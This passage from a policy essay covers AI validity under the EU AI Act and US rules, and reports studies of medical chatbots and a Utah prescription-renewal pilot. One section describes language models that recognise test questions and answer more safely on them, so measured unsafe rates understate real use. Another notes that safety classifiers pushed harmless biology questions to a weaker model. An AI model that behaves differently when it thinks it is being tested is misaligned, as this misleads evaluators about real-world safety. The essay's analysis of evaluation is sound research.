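Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that testing supports and users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Article 15 sets the accuracy requirement itself. The instructions need to include input data specifications and results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". A careful provider would say that it had tested the tool only on people hired in Denmark, but another could print the 80% figure and add that results may vary with local conditions. That warning would be true, but it wouldn't help the Portuguese group estimate its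 own error rate.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and monitor how it works. The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious risk. The Portuguese group breaches Article 26 by using the tool if the instructions limit it to Denmark, but may be complying fully if they don't mention a country. Article 26 doesn't require the group to test the tool on its own applicants first, although a DNA laboratory must do the equivalent with its own samples.

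A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This requirement makes a poor input check, because representativeness is a property of a group and can't be used to decide whether the tool should score a particular applicant. If applicants enter their details on the provider's website, the hotel group may not control the data.

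Monitoring also misses some errors. The group can see how long the people it hires stay, but not how long the people it rejected would have stayed. If the tool wrongly rejects 300 good applicants, the group's staff records won't show it.

Article 26 has extra rules for police who run face searches after an incident. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match, and they must document each use in the case file. The first rule resembles the one that failed to prevent the American wrongful arrests. The second would at least leave a record of the search, but neither sets a minimum image quality.

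### Can a new country turn a deployer into a provider?

Article 25 gives a deployer the provider's duties if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third condition would apply to a hotel group that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. It would not apply to the Portuguese group, because the Danish tool was high-risk from the start.

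The remaining possibility is substantial modification, which Standard Intelligence, in its guidance on providers and deployers, describes as a change that affects the system's compliance with the Act or modifies its intended purpose. The Portuguese group could argue that it used the tool in a new place without changing anything. A regulator could reply that the setting is part of the intended purpose, so using the tool in a new country changes that purpose. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) likewise warns that applying a system in a new context may trigger new requirements.

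Both readings are plausible, and the Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 that could settle the question. If the group's reading prevails, a company that repurposes a chatbot for recruitment would have to do all the testing the Act requires of a provider, while, oddly, one that uses a specialised hiring tool in a country its tests didn't cover might have to do none.

Amendments in 2026 gave new providers more help. The original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, and authorities can fine it if it doesn't. But it is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer could do that with one sentence in its terms, but that sentence, like Amazon's clause in the St. Louis case, would not by itself prevent the use.

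### Self-assessment, late standards and new dates

No outside body has to check the hiring tool before it goes on sale. Under *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process.

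The Danish company has a conflict of interest because it decides whether its data support sales in more countries and earns more if it makes those sales.

Independent assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and products such as medical devices. The Act allows each body to assess only the types of system for which it holds a designation. Remote biometric identification and image-processing software, for example, have separate codes.

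Harmonised standards could make self-assessment more demanding. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so a standard that defined "sufficiently representative" could settle many arguments. But the standards are late. When the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, lawmakers cited delays to standards and national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

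The duties now apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists education, law enforcement and border management in the same group. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Systems on the market before these dates remain exempt until their design changes significantly, and a single earlier sale exempts later copies of the same model. If the Danish company sells its tool to one hotel in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to hotels anywhere in the EU without meeting the high-risk duties. Data-protection law would still apply, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Erosion of scope can happen without any change in design, so it would not by itself end the exemption.

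A much stricter rule in the Act, already in force, bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the Act's preamble cites the scientific limitations of such systems. In PCAST's terms, lawmakers doubted the method's foundational validity, so they did not try to define a set of permitted inputs.

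### NIST's guidance and the rules for US agencies

In the United States, NIST's voluntary playbook covers some questions more directly than the AI Act. It distinguishes construct, internal and external validity, and discusses the use of proxies for attributes such as honesty and "hireability". It also warns about confounding, where a third factor produces a misleading association, and advises developers to document their assumptions and consult experts in the field. The Danish company would find these questions useful but would have no duty to answer them.

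Federal agencies have binding rules for their own use of AI, which Vought (2025) set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* as director of the White House's budget office. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as safety, civil rights or access to employment. They exclude national security systems and don't apply to private employers.

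An agency must test such a system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it can't access the vendor's model, it can send the system test cases and observe the outputs. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and whether the data suit that purpose. Someone who wasn't involved in the development reviews the assessment and comments on it, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must stop any use that doesn't comply.

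If a federal agency had bought the Danish tool, it would therefore have had to test the tool itself. The memo is clearer than the AI Act about new settings. It defines "significant modification" to include a significant change in the context, scope or purpose of use, and it requires agencies to plan how they will reassess a system after one. Similarly, Statement 23 of the Australian government's AI guidance directs agencies to evaluate a model against its "training boundaries" and to consider any change in its operational setting.

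The US rules have large exceptions, and the reviewer works for the agency under review. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver and its justification. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, but the memo doesn't define either limit. An agency could therefore start using a tool on a new population without completing the required tests.

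### The Validity Case

An accurate prediction about a person can still lead to a false claim about them. For example, an employer may correctly predict that an applicant will leave early and then wrongly call that applicant lazy. Mukundan and colleagues think existing rules don't adequately cover this step from data to claim. They propose a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim behind a consequential decision. It would require an institution to substantiate the claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and give people an effective way to challenge and correct the result.

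They base these duties on *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They argue that privacy protects dignity and autonomy, and that an unfounded inference can harm both even when every fact on file is correct. A court could accept the judgment without extending it this far, particularly to private employers. But there is also a practical reason to put the burden of proof on the employer. The employer chose the tool and can ask for its test results, whereas an applicant has no good way to disprove a claim about their character.

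The proposal has seven questions. The right-hand column applies them to the Portuguese hotel group:

| Question | What the hotel group would need to show |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | The tool forecasts a one-year stay in a particular job, not a trait of character |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | How the Danish records treat dismissals and seasonal jobs that ended on time |
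| What could undermine the inference? | Whether pay, housing or working conditions explain who left |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Results for Portuguese applicants, or good reasons why the Danish results carry over |
| What reliance is justified? | Rejecting low scorers works better than alternatives such as a trial task |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named person who can disregard the score and correct the decision |
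| When must reliance change? | Which changes require new validation, and who can suspend the tool |

The fourth question would fill the largest gap in Article 26. The provider would supply evidence of the tool's capabilities and limits, but the deployer would have to justify using it locally. A designated assessor would then reach one of four findings:

- The claim has no defensible meaning. The institution must reformulate or withdraw it before relying on it.
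- The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient. The institution must gather more, narrow the use or hold off, and may not treat the uncertainty as a mark against the person.
- The evidence supports a bounded use. The institution may use the system only within those bounds, with enforceable restrictions and monitoring.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption has failed. The institution must suspend the affected use, find out how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions.

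Mukundan and colleagues work through a hiring case similar to the Portuguese one, but without the change of country. An employer wants to reject applicants automatically using a model that predicts whether they will stay for a year. The model did well on people hired under the old recruitment process, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence.

The proposal makes three claims that need separate evidence. The forecast is supported only for people the employer hired, who may differ from the applicants it turned away. The claim about diligence has no support. People may leave because they lack diligence or because the work is unpleasant, and if both explanations fit the same records, collecting more records of the same kind can't distinguish them. The third claim, that automatic rejection improves recruitment, needs its own test because a good forecast can still lead to a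 bad policy.

The assessor should therefore make the employer remove the claim about diligence, including from its recorded reasons and its guidance to managers. The employer could not reject applicants automatically until there was evidence on the full range of applicants and on the rejection policy. That evidence could include a supervised trial or a comparison with a validated work task. Any approval would name the job family, population, outcome and the model's permitted role in the decision. An applicant could still point to something the model missed, such as a career break, and a reviewer would have to consider whether the forecast applied to that applicant.

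The Portuguese group would probably receive the second finding, because the forecast has a clear meaning but no evidence supports it for local applicants. If the true accuracy is near 80%, measuring it to within five percentage points would require following about 250 people for a year each. Some of them would have to be low scorers whom the group hired anyway. Such a study would be feasible for a large hotel chain but not for a single hotel.

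### Would another document change anything?

Organisations already write down limits that their staff ignore, as the police forces in the wrongful-arrest cases did, and a Validity Case could easily go unread too. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

Under the Validity Case proposal, restrictions must appear in interfaces and staff procedures. At the hotel group, the software could require the job's location and give no score for an untested country, and managers would never see the word "diligence" beside a name. This is a good way to deal with unread documents, but only if someone can compel the company to make the change. Tesla, for example, chose to warn drivers rather than block use when it updated Autopilot. The proposal leaves enforcement powers to whichever law or contract adopts it.

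Finding enough reviewers may be harder. They would need knowledge of the field, access to the evidence, independence and time. Employers could share the provider's evidence, but if 300 of them used the Danish tool, each would still have to justify its own use. The EU has already had to postpone a system that relies mostly on self-assessment, partly because national authorities weren't ready.

Assessors would also have to make value judgements. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold and want the required evidence to depend on how severe and reversible the errors are, who bears them, and what the alternatives are. This is sensible, because an 80% accurate tool may be acceptable for choosing whom to interview first but not for rejecting people outright. But two competent assessors could then reach different findings on the same evidence, and a company could look for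 the more lenient assessor. Mukundan and colleagues recommend setting the standard before testing where feasible, which would reduce this risk.

Nobody has yet tried the Validity Case in practice. The proposal leaves open whether assessors would reach consistent decisions, whether people would obtain effective remedies, and whether decisions would improve compared with existing oversight. Researchers could answer the first question fairly cheaply with a black-box study, giving 30 assessors the same ten files, some with a planted gap such as a missing local test. They would count how many assessors notice the gap and how often the assessors agree. Firearms examiners often disagreed with one another when researchers tested them, so consistency is worth measuring before any law depends on it.

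## General-purpose language models and open-ended inputs

The Danish hiring tool answers one question about one kind of person, so a buyer can at least ask whether anyone tested it on similar applicants. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, replies to any text. Someone who asks it about a rash may next ask for help with a tax form, and the developer has no list of what people will ask.

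### Why the range is hard to state

Even one topic, such as a child's fever, involves many input conditions. Parents write in different languages, and some misspell words or leave out the child's age. A conversation may be one message long or thirty. The company that runs the chatbot may have added standing instructions, called a system prompt, or connected the model to tools such as web search. The model may also have changed since the tests.

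Suppose a tester considers only five languages, three conversation lengths, four system prompts, two versions of the model, and web search on or off. That makes 240 combinations. If each combination requires 299 error-free answers, the number the scanner company needed for a 1% bound, a doctor would have to mark nearly 72,000 answers to cover fevers alone.

Conversations are also hard to test because each message depends on the reply before it. If a new version of the model asks for the child's age and the old one didn't, parents will send the new version different messages. Saved conversations with the old version are then a poor test of the new one.

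Out-of-distribution detection would not identify which inputs to exclude either, since a model may easily answer a strange message well but give a dangerous answer to an ordinary one, such as a question about a baby's fever.

### Scores that change with the wording

Published scores for the same model often differ. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compiled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. Where several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Different prompts and settings are a likely cause.

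In *Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering*, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025) propose using software to rephrase patients' questions and checking whether the answers become inconsistent or unsafe. Testers can also word questions to elicit poor answers, as in a study described in CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, where they deliberately steered chatbots towards misinformation. The study's result is useful as a stress test, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary question gets a poor answer.

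Many tests use a single language. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots, four of them Chinese, 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease. The researchers work at a medical college and a hospital in China, but they asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up. The study therefore didn't test how the chatbots handle questions in Chinese or replies to their answers, both of which patients at that hospital would presumably send.

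### Models that did well until people used them

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. For each one, they chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

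The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model mentioned at least one relevant condition:

| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
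| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants' own answers were even worse. With any of the three models, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The group without an assigned model had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. Participants with a model chose the right action at most 44.2% of the time, about as often as the other group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

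Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information, so some of the loss occurred before the model could help. More occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

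The wording of messages also affected the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The 94.9% average for the models alone applies only to complete descriptions written by doctors, which patients rarely send. Two cheaper kinds of test would not have revealed the problem. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on a scenario were unrelated to how well people did on it.

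The models date from 2024, and the participants were English speakers acting out written scenarios. Today's models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains would help real users, and finding out would take another trial with people.

Medical training may also change the result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on cases of joint and immune disease. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The tasks differ too much from those in Bean and colleagues' trial for a direct comparison, but a test on medical students is weak evidence about the general public.

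### 888 answers from four chatbots

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 primary care questions to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama through the public websites in late 2024. Fifteen doctors marked the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The researchers did not study what people did with the answers.

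The doctors called an answer unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient. Claude gave unsafe answers 5.0% of the time, Llama 13.1% and GPT-4o 13.5%. The share of answers with any serious problem ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The most common fault was failing to ask for information. For example, several chatbots suggested giving water to a sick or constipated child without first asking the child's age, although giving water to a young baby can kill it.

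The conditions of this test were also narrow. Each conversation ended after one answer, although a parent might have mentioned the child's age in a second message. Meta also updated its website partway through, so 15 of Llama's answers came from version 3.0 and the rest from 3.1. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to keep the model version constant, but testers can't do that on a public website.

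In Draelos and colleagues' study, only one doctor marked the answers to each question, and doctors often disagree about safety. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians' agreement on safety scored between 0.44 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second doctor might have put some of the answers Draelos and colleagues studied in the other category.

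The counts are also small. Claude's 5.0% represents 11 unsafe answers, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 9%. Only 19 questions concerned pregnancy, so a chatbot that gave no unsafe answers to them could still answer up to 14.6% of questions on that subject unsafely.

Draelos and colleagues apply the 5% rate to 43 million monthly questions and conclude that chatbots give over 2 million unsafe answers a month. This goes beyond their evidence, because they chose questions that ask for advice, since those can do the most harm, and people also ask chatbots many safer questions. The true figure could be much lower, or higher if long conversations make the answers worse.

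A more recent study, *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, found similar rates when it tested five chatbots on nerve pain caused by diabetes. Raters judged 9.3% of 300 answers unsafe or potentially unsafe, with rates ranging from 5.0% for ChatGPT to 15.0% for Doubao. The two studies used different questions and definitions, so the similar rates don't mean that chatbots have failed to improve.

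### Four ways to narrow the inputs

A company can restrict a language model in at least four ways:

| Restriction | Example | Input check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and interface | Only renewing listed prescriptions | Software compares the drug with a list | What patients write about their health |
| Users | Only clinicians | Proof of a licence | Topics the tests did not cover |
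| Language | Only English | Software identifies the language | Dialect, spelling and missing facts |
| Single requests | No virology | A classifier reads each message | Requests the classifier misjudges |

Restricting the task does the most to make testing manageable, because it defines what counts as a good answer. BMJ (2025) contrasts "everything chatbots" with models built for one purpose, such as summarising notes for a clinician to review.

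Restricting who can use a model makes sense where a user's training changes the risk. *MedRiskEval* (2025), a set of medical safety tests, starts from the observation that patients, clinicians and general users face different risks from the same model. Limiting a model to the languages it was tested in is easy to enforce, but it excludes people who may already find it hard to see a doctor.

### Too dangerous or merely untested?

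Developers can use classifiers to block requests because a good answer would be dangerous, or because nobody knows whether the model would answer well. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screened for danger. They sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the user saw a notice each time.

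Anthropic restricted the use of Fable 5 for biology because the model was too capable, and a malicious user might have learned something from it that they could not have found elsewhere. Selected organisations could use the same model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed. This would make little sense if Anthropic were worried about wrong answers.

Tests showing that a model is excellent at designing viruses strengthen the case for refusing such requests as dangerous, while tests showing that it reads blood results accurately remove the case for refusing those requests as untested. A danger check can also give harmless users worse answers, as happened when someone with an innocent biology question got the weaker model.

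In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use requests. The change cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, so Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms and laboratory results. The tests behind this change measured how well the classifier detects dangerous requests, not how often Fable 5 misreads a laboratory result.

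Classifiers can also complicate outside testing by sending some requests to a weaker model, so a hospital that tests Fable 5 needs to record which model wrote each answer. Hidden limits are a worse problem because a tester can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or the limit. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's use for AI research and dropped the policy after complaints.

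### Prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot scheme in Utah comes closer to refusing inputs because they are untested. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot made by Doctronic to renew a prescription. The chatbot asks about symptoms, other medicines and changes in the patient's health, and can approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the chatbot can't issue a new prescription or change a treatment plan.

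Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic limited the pilot to 191 common drugs. Some exclusions, such as the ban on controlled substances, are about danger, while others depend on evidence. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs for safety, including some for diabetes, and hopes to add more drugs once the system has been "proven safe and effective".

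The evidence is supposed to build up one drug class at a time. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each class before the system can handle that class alone, after which the company will check a random 10%. This also works as an input check, because renewals in a class that hasn't reached 250 still go to a doctor. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a weaker plan, with live review of only the first 250 patients and later review of the next 1,000.

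If 250 reviews of a drug class find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. But if patients ask equally often for 20 drugs in the class, each drug gets only 12 or 13 reviews, and the upper bound for a single drug is above 20%. The state would also need to set a minimum rate of agreement, because a system with 25 errors in 250 reviews would still meet a requirement based only on the number of reviews.

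Results from the first five months show why the reviews matter. Before the launch, Doctronic had said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the pilot, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. Counting approval by either doctor raises the figure to 97%, but this is generous, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved.

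The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new symptom, as many of Bean and colleagues' participants might have, the reviewing doctor would not know about it either. The state has started an independent review, which could check some cases by having a doctor interview the patient from scratch.

When the system recommended against renewal, the doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of cases. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. That would be reasonable, but the earlier reviews would then no longer apply to the system, at least for borderline cases. Language coverage is a similar problem. The Utah Office of AI Policy lists multilingual support among the benefits people have reported, but a drug class could pass its 250 reviews with very few of them in Spanish.

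Patients outside the permitted range can still consult a doctor. When the reporter for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) asked for a normally eligible drug, the system refused and referred the request to a video consultation. This is better than refusal alone, as long as enough doctors are available.

The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene. In April, the state's medical licensing board, which learned of the scheme only after it had started, asked for it to be suspended. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) lists pilots by three more companies in October, but Doctronic's results are not evidence for those pilots.

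### When a model recognises a test

Test questions often look different from ordinary ones. A medical exam question gives every relevant fact and a list of lettered answers, while a patient might type "How do I get rid of my headache?" A model that has learned from examples of tests may respond differently to inputs that resemble test questions.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 6% of ordinary questions but only 1% of questions it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80% of the test questions, the measured rate will be 2%, a third of the rate in use. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 6%. Being part of a test is therefore an input condition, and most users' questions do not meet it.

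Reuel and colleagues include "contamination, gaming & awareness" among the subjects a full test report should cover. Contamination means the test questions were in the model's training data, which can raise the score without improving the model's performance in use.

Testers can reduce the problem by making their questions harder to distinguish from real ones. Draelos and colleagues did this to some extent by typing common search-engine questions into public websites. The Utah reviews go further by using real patients' requests, but they would lose this advantage if the system's instructions revealed that a doctor was checking every answer.

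### Writing down the test conditions

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of published language model results lacked at least one basic detail of the test conditions needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the setting that controls how much the answers vary. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

Their evaluation cards collect public information about a benchmark, a model and a test run in one record. The cards also trace each score to the part of the benchmark it came from, so a reader can see that a claim about mathematics rests on, say, a set of advanced problems. Software fills in most of the card from existing sources, which is sensible because few developers complete long forms. If nobody published a setting, the card can only flag the gap.

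Evaluation cards describe completed tests, whereas *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process that starts before testing, with the organisation that wants to use the system. Its staff and others affected describe the work, its constraints and their concerns. Evaluators turn these descriptions into a Context Brief, which states what to measure, what evidence would count, and whether the model's outputs alone can provide that evidence or evaluators must observe people at work.

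In their example, a rail operator wants to use an AI system to rank job applicants and a chatbot to answer recruiters' questions about them. Recruiters under time pressure might simply take the applicants at the top of the list. Testing the ranking alone would not reveal this, just as exam questions did not reveal the trouble that Bean and colleagues' participants had. The Context Brief would include an instruction for evaluators to watch recruiters using the tool.

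Context specification would help a buyer find the input conditions that matter, but it doesn't set a required level of performance or limit use. Mukundan and colleagues' Validity Case would add a limit on use.

### The case for leaving the input open

Much of a general model's value comes from handling requests that nobody foresaw. Draelos and colleagues mention reports that ChatGPT helped to identify a boy's rare spinal condition and sent a man with dangerous muscle breakdown to hospital. Few developers would have thought to test either case. These stories don't show how often chatbots help, and the same paper mentions an elderly man whom ChatGPT falsely reassured during a minor stroke. A rule that allowed only tested questions would have prevented all three answers.

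As in eye screening, the harm a refusal does depends on what people would do instead. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people without an assigned model did at least as well as those with one, so refusing their questions would have done them little harm. A patient in a rural area who can't get a prescription renewed may go without the medicine. A narrow limit on inputs could harm that patient much more, so tests that widen the limit would also be more useful to them.

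A company can also limit what a model may do while leaving people free to ask it anything. A general assistant could discuss any drug but be blocked from sending a pharmacy an order for any drug that wasn't tested. Software can enforce this limit reliably because the number of drugs is finite, unlike the number of possible messages.

Limits on actions don't prevent bad advice, such as telling someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down. Warnings may not help much, since patients can ignore them. For some questions, the developer could require the user to supply a missing fact before the model answers. For example, a chatbot that had to ask a child's age before advising on fever or feeding could still take questions from every parent, and its developer could test the answers separately for newborns and older children.
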